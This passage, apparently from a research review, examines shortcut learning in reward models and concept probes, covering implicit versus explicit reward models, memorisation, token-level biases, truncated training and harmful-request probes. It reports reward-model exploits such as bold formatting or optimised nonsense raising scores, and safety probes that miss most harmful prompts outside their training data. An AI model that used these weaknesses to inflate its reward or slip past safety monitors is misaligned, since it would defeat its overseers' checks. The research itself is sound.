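- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- The training data are separable, meaning that each kind of model is able to rank every training pair correctly.

Training uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, and the implicit model's reference is its starting point. The test pairs are one-token responses that never occur as responses in the training set.

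Under these conditions, both models eventually rank all training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy is exactly 50% at every point in training, because it gives both responses in each pair the same reward. The proof is short. Training changes the vector U_v only if v occurs as a response in the training set, so the vectors of two unseen tokens a and b never move. Both tokens answer the same prompt, so softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both. What remains of the gap is

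r(x,a) − r(x,b) = β(U_a − U_b)·h − β(U_a − U_b)·h = 0

where the first term comes from the trained model and the second from the reference. Better hidden states would not help, since the gap is zero whatever h is.

The result for the explicit model uses the max-margin separator, the shortest vector u* that satisfies u*·(h⁺ − h⁻) ≥ 1 for every training pair. Of all the directions that rank the training pairs correctly, u* has the largest margin on the hardest pair. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable logistic regression converges to this direction. After enough training, the explicit model therefore correctly ranks every test pair that u* does.

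The theorem shows that an explicit model can generalise to unseen tokens, but whether it does depends on the underlying language model's hidden states. If the clearest difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" reflects their spelling, u* may follow the spelling and misrank "certainly" and "nope".

Im and Li proved in 2025 that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training. As Razin and colleagues point out, the theorem therefore does not mean that implicit models simply memorise examples. Im and Li's result fits the agreement experiment described earlier, where implicit models ranked the original responses perfectly on 40 new prompts.

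### Why accuracy on paraphrases fell below chance

In that experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the entire model, including the layers that produce hidden states, and used responses several tokens long. They repeated it with four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. The implicit models' accuracy on paraphrases was about 2%, even on the training prompts. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

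The explicit models' perfect accuracy on the paraphrases matches the theorem. The researchers computed the max-margin separator on each language model's hidden states for the original responses, before any reward training. It ranked all paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the others. The hidden states therefore already had a direction that separated agreement from disagreement in both wordings.

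An accuracy of 2% needs a different explanation from the tie in the theorem, which would give 50%. The tie occurs because both one-token answers follow the same context and lose the same amount to softmax. In the experiment, the final words follow different lead-ins: "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Suppose that after the first lead-in, the language model gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.5 each, and after the second, it gives "no" and "nope" 0.5 each. Suppose also that the hidden state after the first lead-in resembles those before "yes" in training, and the one after the second resembles those before "no". Using the same units as before:

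1. Training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 in the first context, so "certainly" loses 0.5.
2. Training lowers the logit of "no" by 1 in the second context, so "nope" gains 0.5.

The response that disagrees now scores higher, and this can happen on every pair. An implicit model can therefore rank paraphrases in reverse because the language model treats their contexts as similar to those in training.

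The lead-ins may also contribute in a simpler way. Both paraphrased chosen responses begin with "My". In training, half of the rejected responses begin with "My" ("My judgement: no"), but none of the chosen responses do. The implicit model can therefore learn to lower the probability of "My" as a first word, which counts against the paraphrased chosen responses. The paraphrased rejected responses begin with "I", which no training response does.

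The paraphrases therefore share some tokens with the training data, and the accuracies don't show how much of the failure comes from "My" and how much from the final words. Comparing the rewards token by token would separate the two. Either way, the implicit models relied on wording instead of agreement. The explicit models could have used the same cue but did not.

### Results on chat and maths data

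Responses written from a few templates are an extreme case, so Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model on existing preference data. They used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which contains general chat, and 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains solutions to maths problems. They again trained all parameters, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds. Both kinds of reward model fitted the training data about equally well, with accuracies above 99%.

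The researchers produced token-level shifts by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in 200 UltraFeedback test pairs with as little word overlap as possible, and translate the originals into French and Spanish. Of the 40 paraphrases they checked by hand, 39 preserved the meaning. They also tested on maths and code pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows average accuracy over the six language models, in percent.

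| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
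| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit model was more accurate on the paraphrases in all 18 comparisons (six language models with three seeds each). It was more accurate by more than one percentage point in 13 of 18 comparisons in French and 16 of 18 in Spanish. With only 200 test pairs, chance can shift an accuracy by about 3 points, so the average gap in French is much weaker evidence than the average gap on the paraphrases.

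These results support the claim that explicit models are more accurate on reworded responses, but not that rewording hurts implicit models more. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for explicit models and only 3 to 3.4 for implicit ones. If reliance on particular tokens were the whole explanation, translation into French should hurt implicit models more than an English paraphrase does, but it hurt them less.

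Most of the gap already existed with the original wording, where the explicit models led by 10.6 points. Razin and colleagues attribute this lead to the same cause, because new test responses express familiar kinds of content in different words. That is plausible, but comparing original and reworded responses then can't isolate the effect of tokens. One could test the explanation by checking whether the gap grows as test responses share fewer words with the training data.

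The gap is much larger in the maths experiment. Implicit models trained on RewardMATH fell from 97.2% on held-out pairs to 51.5% on the maths pairs from RewardBench, while explicit models reached 98.8%. Razin and colleagues count this as a token-level shift because both datasets contain maths. But the RewardBench pairs aren't rewordings of the RewardMATH pairs, and they may differ in format or in how the wrong answers were produced. The explicit models' near-perfect score could also partly reflect a cue that both datasets share, which a bag-of-words baseline would help detect.

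Implicit models did as well or better in several tests on a new domain. After training on chat, they scored 73.7% on RewardBench maths, compared with 51.3% for explicit models. This is almost the reverse of the result after training on maths. Implicit models were also better on code after either training. Razin and colleagues leave the reasons to future work and say other factors probably affect generalisation too. Developers who expect their reward model to face new domains therefore can't assume the explicit design is safer.

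Two further comparisons support the token-based explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers trained an explicit reward model on the average hidden state across all response tokens, and an implicit one without the reference model. The gap remained in both cases, so it doesn't come from reading intermediate hidden states or from subtracting the reference model's log-probability.

They also trained generative reward models, which prompt a language model to judge whether a response is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like implicit models, these use a token probability, but it is always the probability of the same token, whatever words the response contains. After training on maths, their accuracy on RewardBench maths was 91.8%, compared with 98.8% for explicit models and 51.5% for implicit models. On the reworded chat responses, they averaged 66.6%, about the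 same as explicit models. This suggests that the problem comes from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

### Is generating harder than verifying?

A rival explanation is that an implicit model might have to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them, and producing them is often harder. An explicit model only has to recognise them, whereas training an implicit model also raises the relative probability of good responses in a language model that can generate them.

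*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this difference to explain why training a reward model first and then optimising a language model against it often works better than DPO. It proves that, under ideal conditions, the two approaches reach the same solution if the explicit and implicit models can represent the same reward functions. But in summarisation experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o preferred the summaries from ordinary DPO to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. This rose to 56.1% when an explicit reward model ranked newly generated summaries for the DPO training. The paper argues that learning a simple reward model takes less data than learning a language model that writes well, and that optimising against the reward model only requires searching among language models that are optimal for some simple reward model.

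Razin and colleagues accept that this may help explain differences between the resulting language models, but they deny that it explains why implicit models rank responses less accurately. Their first theorem shows that an implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even though the probability of generating a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If β and δ are both 0.01, that factor is about 2.7, so a language model that originally generated a correct response once in a billion attempts would still do so fewer than three times in a billion.

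With a larger margin, such as δ = 1, and the same β, the factor is e¹⁰⁰. If a model beat every possible wrong response by this margin, its odds of generating a correct response would have to grow by at least that factor, so it would become good at generating correct responses unless its initial chance of success was extremely small. The theorem therefore separates ranking from generating when the margin is small relative to β, or when the problem is so large that even a huge constant factor makes no difference. Ordinary preference data require less than the theorem's definition, since the model only has to rank particular wrong responses below particular right ones.

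The experiment tests such a case with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding a valid one is hard in general. Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs, each with 10 vertices. Each prompt described a graph. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

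Both designs, built on the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, ranked all training pairs correctly. On the test graphs, the explicit models were 98.0% accurate and the implicit models 99.3%. When the researchers asked the implicit models to generate a cycle for each graph, none of the answers was correct, even for graphs whose solutions had been in the training data. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which can grow without the chosen response becoming likely.

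The researchers drew only one answer per graph. A random ordering of ten vertices follows a given cycle about once in 181,000 attempts, so the implicit models could have become considerably better than guessing without producing a correct answer. They still clearly couldn't generate correct answers reliably, yet they ranked answers slightly better than the explicit models did. Difficulty in generating answers is therefore not enough to make an implicit model rank them badly, but this one synthetic task doesn't rule out that such difficulty contributes to the gap on chat data.

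### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of fixed hidden states removes an obvious way for an implicit model to generalise. In ordinary training, the model can also learn to prefer "yes" to "no" by moving the hidden state h before the answer in the direction U_yes − U_no. This changes the gap between the logits of "certainly" and "nope" in proportion to

(U_certainly − U_nope)·(U_yes − U_no)

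If the token vectors encode agreement, this product is positive and the model learns to prefer "certainly" as well. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the hidden states adds terms to their formula, but argue from their experiments that these terms don't cancel the effect. In the agreement experiment, the terms were clearly too weak to make the implicit models generalize to unseen tokens. On the chat data, implicit models got 58% to 62% of the reworded pairs right, so the theorem's 50% should not be read as a prediction for real reward models.

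The theorem covers only single-token responses, which also makes its case more extreme than ordinary text. Two long English answers share many words with each other and with the training data, and an implicit model can learn something useful from all of these words. More training data would leave fewer tokens unseen. The experiments used at most 2,000 pairs and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the gap would persist in much larger reward models with far more data.

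Separability is the least restrictive assumption, since all the models in the chat and maths experiments fitted their training pairs almost perfectly. The theorem's most robust lesson is that an implicit model has a separate vector for each token, so what it learns about one token transfers to another only if something else connects them. The explicit model uses a single vector for all responses and relies on the hidden states to connect different tokens.

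There seems to be no direct rebuttal so far. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites the paper and still builds a training method on implicit rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) suggests instead that DPO generalises poorly because its preference data may cover too few of the responses that the language model produces. The two accounts are compatible, because a narrow dataset also leaves more tokens unseen, but they suggest different remedies. Collecting preferences on newly generated responses would address poor coverage in either design, while changing the design would address only the dependence on tokens.

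*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, shows a difference in the same direction as Razin and colleagues' chat results. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored as an implicit reward model, averaged 55.4, while the explicit model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.7. But different developers trained the two models with different recipes, so being implicit or explicit may account for only part of the difference.

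## What reward models trained on human preferences respond to

In most of the reward-model experiments so far, researchers planted a cue or reworded responses to remove it. Ordinary preference data contain many weak cues, and nobody knows in advance which a reward model will use. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) looked for these cues by measuring which preference pairs a reward model gets right without training on them and which it has to memorise.

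### Counterfactual memorisation

Let p = σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) be the probability that a reward model gives to the annotator's actual choice. The counterfactual memorisation (CM) of a pair is

CM = E[p | pair in the training data] − E[p | pair not in the training data]

where E is an average over reward models trained on different subsets of the data. If the models that trained on a pair give it an average p of 0.9 and the others give it 0.4, its CM is 0.5, and the models needed to see that particular pair. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, the CM is 0.02, and they would have got the pair right anyway.

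Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 models per dataset, with each pair included in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other 5. They held out whole users rather than single pairs so that a model could not learn a person's tastes from that person's other choices.

The two datasets differ in how many language models wrote the responses. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who chatted with language models and rated each response from 1 to 100. Models from a pool of 21 answered the first prompt of each conversation, and the highest-rated one wrote all later responses. Community, the English part of a larger dataset, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. A single language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and the user picked the best one.

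The reward models are built on Llama-3.2-1B, which is small for this purpose. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one. It then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community by the end of training. The extra training makes memorisation easier to study, but these models probably memorised more than a developer would normally allow.

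A shortcut that works throughout a dataset has a CM near zero. A reward model that had learned from Puri and Prakash's polite answers to favour exclamation marks would rank a new pair with a mark about as well as one it had trained on. CM is high for exceptions to the rule the model has learned, because the model can get those right only by memorising them. Finding the rule requires checking which unseen pairs the models get right.

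### Predicting which pairs the models get right

Verhoeven and colleagues annotated each response with 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complies with the request. They added the datasets' own metadata, including which language model wrote the response and who rated it. A small neural network then predicted each pair's average p from the differences between the chosen and rejected responses. For unseen pairs, it explained 52% of the variance in average p on PRISM and 38% on Community.

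They used SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features, to find out which features mattered. The table gives the average size of the contributions for six groups of features. Only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | Community, seen pairs | Community, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
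| Strength of the human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Length and complexity contribute at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The models tend to get a pair right without training on it when the chosen response is longer or more complex than the rejected one, but tend to need that training when it is shorter. A separate analysis of hidden states showed a similar pattern in PRISM, where the pairs with the highest CM typically had brief chosen responses, sometimes only one word. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models over-generalise a preference for length and then memorise the exceptions.

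The models also readily predict that a user will prefer a response that complies with the prompt, but they have to memorise cases where the user preferred a refusal. The same is true of cases where the user preferred a non-English response.

A rule against refusals would transfer badly to some other datasets. In the Safety part of RewardBench 2, the UNMASK audit found apologetic refusals only among the chosen responses. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used set of response pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports nearly the same refusal rate for chosen and rejected responses, about 72% to 73%. These rates are so high that the detector probably counted much more than outright refusals.

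### Model identity and recruitment wave

On PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written the response. The reward models never received this information directly, but their ranking of the 21 language models was close to the users' own, with a Kendall's τ of 0.81 to 0.85. This means the two rankings put more than 90% of model pairs in the same order. When a user preferred a response from one of the less popular models, the reward models did much worse on pairs they had not trained on.

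Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models detect each language model's style and associate it with approval. That would be a shortcut, since a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. But good models also tend to write good answers, so a reward model that measured quality accurately would rank the 21 models much as the users do. Its scores would also conflict with the choice of a user who preferred a weaker model's response for a personal reason. The two explanations predict different scores when a response's style doesn't match its quality. Researchers could test them by having one language model reword all the responses, or by using responses from models absent from the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend the second test for benchmarks.

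On Community, where all responses come from one model, the users' traits contributed the most on unseen pairs. Much of this effect came from people with at most a secondary education, whose choices the reward models predicted poorly without training on them. These people did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in what they talked about, but almost all joined in a second recruitment wave meant to add less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was built.

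This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The second wave consisted almost entirely of less educated people, so the effects of recruitment and education cannot be separated. It is also unclear whether the models learned to detect the group. If they had learned a feature that all its members share, their predictions for held-out members should have improved, because other members were still in the training data. These users' choices may vary more from person to person or contain more careless ratings, and a model can only memorise such choices.

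The strength of the human preference also has a much larger effect on seen pairs than on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as wasted memorisation, since an ideal reward model would generalise to the obvious cases and memorise the difficult ones. For PRISM, part of the effect may come from the training loss, which included the strength of each preference. Community has no strength ratings, so they estimated strength from the choices of different users who saw the same responses, and the effect appears there too.

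Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model to check whether their results depended on using a small language model. The memorisation values for individual pairs were strongly correlated across the two sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. Many reward models in use are larger still, and Verhoeven and colleagues don't claim that the check covers models above 10 billion parameters. They also describe all their results as associations, and say that showing causation would require controlled edits to the models' internal representations.

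### Separating length from vocabulary

Length is a cue in its own right, but it can make ordinary words look like cues. Suppose every chosen response has 300 words and every rejected one has 150, and "however" occurs at random about once in 200 words in both. The chance that a response contains "however" at least once is then

- 1 − e^(−300/200) ≈ 0.78 for a chosen response
- 1 − e^(−150/200) ≈ 0.53 for a rejected one

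About 60% of the responses that contain "however" are therefore chosen. With 1,000 pairs, the word would have a z-score of about 7, well above Gardner and colleagues' threshold, even though writers used it equally often in both kinds of response.

A bag-of-words baseline can also confuse vocabulary with length. If it gives every word the same positive weight, its score is proportional to the length of the response. To measure what vocabulary adds, a researcher can replace the counts with relative frequencies, such as uses per hundred words, or compare only responses of similar length. Unlike length, formatting consists of tokens, such as asterisks and bullet points, so a researcher can test its effect by deleting them.

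The length cue also varies between datasets. Chosen responses in HH-RLHF are only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones on average, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* finds that length alone does not separate the two. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which reward models overvalued length. They also cite experiments in which language models trained with a simple measure of surface features were often almost as good as those trained with a reward model.

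### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Scoring every token is a more direct way to find out how a reward model treats individual tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the response, and sorted the tokens by score. The vocabularies, which include fragments of words, computer code and emoji, have about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2.

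The table describes the results for two models from the same developer.

| Reward model | Among the highest-scoring tokens | Among the lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | "love", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | "Hitler", "murderers", words for rape, slurs |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | "freedom", "love", "life", "imagination", "opportunity" | ".assertFalse", ".startswith", "homosexuals", "jihadists" |

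Some of these scores are reasonable, since "love" is a better answer than "murderers" or a piece of code. The low score for "homosexuals" is harder to defend. It was the second lowest among the tokens that Christian and colleagues list for the Llama-based model, and "blacks" also scored near the bottom in the Gemma-based model. They suggest that words for minority groups occur disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses of the training data. If so, these words are label-bearing tokens, and the reward models learned a shortcut from them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Counting the words in chosen and rejected responses would be a first step, though poor documentation of the training data makes it hard to trace any particular behaviour to its source.

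The prompt affects the scores. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, negative words generally scored higher than positive ones. A reward model that only added up fixed values for words could not do this. But a few words seem to score badly whatever the question. For the Gemma-based model, a search for the lowest-scoring two- or three-token sequences found ones containing "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt. A bad answer to one question would normally be a better answer to its opposite, so the low scores probably reflect the word itself more than its fit with the question.

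The same search found a clear effect of formatting. For the "greatest" prompt, the Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of about 4.6, and 9.0 when it was surrounded by double asterisks, which mark bold type. The difference is more than three times the standard deviation of the model's scores for single tokens. For longer responses, the search found high-scoring nonsense, such as a response about the worst thing ever that begins "PHD HERE Never measurable". An optimiser looked specifically for such strings, so they show that high-scoring nonsense exists, but not how often it would win in an ordinary comparison.

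Christian and colleagues also report that reward models score common English words higher than rare ones, which they compare to people's tendency to like what they have often seen. Because positive words are more common than negative ones, the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The link between word frequency and score then remained significant in 8 of 10 models for the "worst" prompt, but in only 5 for "greatest" and 2 for "best". The evidence that reward models generally score common words higher is therefore weaker than it appears without this control.

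### Disagreement between models and the one-token objection

The one-token answers used in this method are very unlike the reward models' training data. Preference pairs mostly contain whole sentences or paragraphs, and they don't show whether ".assertFalse" is a worse answer than other code, so many of the scores are extrapolations. Gardner and colleagues' single-word inputs raised a similar problem. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that single-token responses limit the conclusions one can draw, and that it is unclear how these scores would affect a language model in training.

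Another of their experiments partly answers the objection. They took about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors rank them by choosing between two at a time. They then had each reward model score every item as a response to a prompt asking for the greatest one. The items average about two words, and all are meaningful. The mean τ between pairs of reward models was 0.55, so two models put about 78% of item pairs in the same order on average. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for another and "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. Meaningless tokens cannot explain this disagreement. But the question has no correct answer, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any model is wrong.

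The reward models agreed with the website's visitors even less, ordering about 65% of pairs the same way (mean τ of 0.29). The largest gaps involved sexual content and identity groups. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the reward models' rankings. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, but this gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

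### Word preferences inherited from the language model

Some preferences for particular words don't come from the preference data. The two models in the table share a developer and preference data, yet the one built on Gemma ranks "love" first and the one built on Llama ranks "freedom" first. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigated this difference using the same ten reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

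The reward models scored 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for 27 prompts about the worst thing. The difference is moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

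The underlying language models have the same leanings. To compare them, Christian and colleagues adapted the formula for an implicit reward, treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that someone had trained further. The reward for a token is then ln(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. Very rare tokens can dominate this measure, so they multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

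score = ½(p + q)(ln q − ln p)

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a score of only 0.000003. A rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gives a log ratio of 1.6 and a score of 0.48. By this measure, "Freedom" ranked first for Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of the mark for bold type. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models compared.

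The researchers then trained reward models on identical data from the two starting points and reported that the difference was surprisingly durable. This makes sense because an explicit reward model scores the language model's hidden states, so it can inherit associations that no annotator expressed.

An inherited preference does not meet the definition of a shortcut, because it need not predict the label in the training data. Replacing "love" with "freedom" in a response and measuring the change in score would reveal such a preference, whereas counting words in chosen and rejected responses would not. This is a reason to run such tests on the finished reward model as well as auditing its data.

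### Training on the first part of each response

If a reward model relies on the content of the whole response, training it on responses with most of the text removed should make it less accurate. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the beginning of every response in three preference datasets, up to a fixed share of its tokens. They trained Gemma-2B reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows the accuracies in percent.

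| Training data and test category | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, overall | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 69.9 |
| Skywork, chat | 80.7 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Skywork, hard chat | 70.4 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Skywork, safety | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Skywork, reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
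| RLHFlow, overall | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 55.6 |

Training on only the first 40% to 50% of each response gave about the same overall accuracy as training on full responses, and higher accuracy on RLHFlow. Qi and colleagues conclude that the difference between good and bad responses is concentrated in the early tokens. They warn that training on such data may improve a model's test scores while moving the model further from what people value.

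Large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall figures. With Skywork's responses cut to 40% of their length, accuracy fell by 10 points on chat but rose by almost 11 on reasoning. The later parts of responses therefore contained something useful for chat. For reasoning, the model may have learned a rule from them that was wrong for the test pairs, such as a preference for some feature of long solutions. The swings are also large enough to suggest that training runs differ a lot by chance. On RLHFlow, for example, reasoning accuracy was 60% with full responses, 84% at half length and 57% at a quarter.

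A shortcut would explain why so little text is enough. An opening such as "I'm sorry" often marks a refusal, and a few sentences may identify which language model wrote a response. But quality can also show early. In Qi and colleagues' example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, each response states its answer in the first sentence, so a reader who knows the correct answer can judge the responses from that sentence alone. The steady accuracy on safety fits both explanations, since the opening usually reveals whether a response refuses, and refusing a harmful request may be what makes it better.

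Truncating each response to the same percentage of its length doesn't remove the length cue. Cutting responses of 500 and 300 tokens to 40% leaves 200 and 120 tokens, so a rule that favours the longer response still ranks the pair the same way. Cutting all responses to the same number of tokens would remove most of this cue.

Showing people the shortened responses could separate the two readings. If they made the same choices as the original annotators about as often as the reward model does, quality would be visible early in a response. If they did much worse, the reward model would be relying on something in the openings that people don't use. The experiment shows that the start of a response is often enough to predict the label, but not why.

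### Evidence against a purely stylistic explanation

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) provides some evidence that reward models respond to more than style. The benchmark has 2,830 response pairs, each with a question and a list of what a particular user wants from the answer. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses, following the list for the chosen one and deliberately avoiding it for the rejected one. The reward models normally see only the question and the responses, not the list. The best model in the main comparison reached 76% accuracy.

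Because one language model wrote both responses under different instructions, the pairs could contain stylistic cues. Ma and colleagues trained two logistic regressions to detect them:

- One used the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". Its accuracy was 61% to 65%, depending on the subject area.
- The other used five measurements: the number of tokens, the number of sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Its accuracy was 62% to 65%.

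When another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reworded every response while keeping its meaning, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The paper concludes that the reward models don't rely on superficial cues.

The classifiers are weak evidence for this conclusion. Each style classifier scored 64%, the same as the average of the six reward models on the original responses in the rewording experiment, where individual models scored 60% to 68%. This match doesn't show that the reward models use style, because the classifiers were trained on pairs from the benchmark, but style could account for most of the reward models' accuracy. The classifiers also ignored content words by design, so they would miss many token cues. A full bag-of-words baseline would include those words, but papers on preference data rarely report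 one.

The rewording experiment is better evidence because it tests the reward models themselves. Their accuracy should have dropped if they had relied on exact phrases, but it stayed the same. This may be because the chosen responses were better in ways that rewording doesn't change. Human raters scored the chosen responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, so the pairs differ somewhat in general quality as well as in fit with the user's wishes.

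Two details make the result less certain. Ma and colleagues report that rewording made the chosen and rejected responses less similar to each other, but not how many of the original words remained. The starting accuracies also don't match their main results. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 68.5% across the three subject areas in the main comparison, but 62.0% in the rewording experiment before any rewording. That gap is three times as large as the biggest effect of rewording.

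Razin and colleagues' explicit reward models lost 6.5 points on reworded chat responses, which seems to conflict with this result. But their paraphrases avoided the original words as far as possible, and their models were trained on only 2,000 pairs. A developer's reward model trained on far more data may depend less on any one wording, because that data will contain many more ways of saying the same thing.

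## What concept probes respond to

A probe does not change the language model, so it can respond to a word only if the hidden states already encode that word in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

### How much of the wording survives

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on each layer of 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted the dictionary form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked", from the hidden state at the word's position. On English text, accuracy was 80% to 100% in the early layers and fell with depth, though less in large models than in BERT and its relatives. In Turkish, it fell from 95% to 25%.

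Selectivity was close to zero, meaning the probes learned random labels for words about as well as the real ones. Li and Subramani infer that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. The low selectivity also matters for shortcuts because it shows that a linear probe can attach almost any label to a word.

In the middle layers, probes on the full hidden state got roughly 60% to 90% of the words right, while probes on the attention mechanism's output alone got 20% to 40%. This is unsurprising, since attention mainly brings in context.

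In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a probe to recover the exact token instead of its dictionary form. The probe maps a hidden state to a new vector and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. It was very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end. Probing a later layer therefore does not reliably protect against a word shortcut.

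A layer from which tokens are hard to read can still depend heavily on wording. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with groups of three sentences, along the lines of:

- "A black dog chases a cat."
- "A cat flees from a black dog."
- "A black cat chases a dog."

A layer passes if the first two sentences, which have the same meaning, are closer to each other than either is to the third. Failures were most common in the middle layers, where individual tokens were hardest to decode. Even models trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together had trouble when only a colour, size or relation changed. The result shows that wording strongly influences the overall geometry of the hidden state. It doesn't rule out a direction that follows meaning, because distance depends on every direction, while a probe can use just one.

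### Near-perfect probes for harmful requests

The most detailed study of shortcut learning in a concept probe is *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which examined probes that detect harmful requests. It used seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it trained a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each prompt. Each training set combined one collection of harmless prompts with one of harmful prompts. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same collections was above 98%.

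They then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on Dolly, which contains only harmless prompts, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. Because each test set contains only one kind of prompt, the table gives the share of prompts that the probe flagged as harmful, for two of the models.

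| Model and source of harmful training prompts | Held-out accuracy | Dolly flagged (harmless) | HarmBench flagged (harmful) | AdvBench flagged (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
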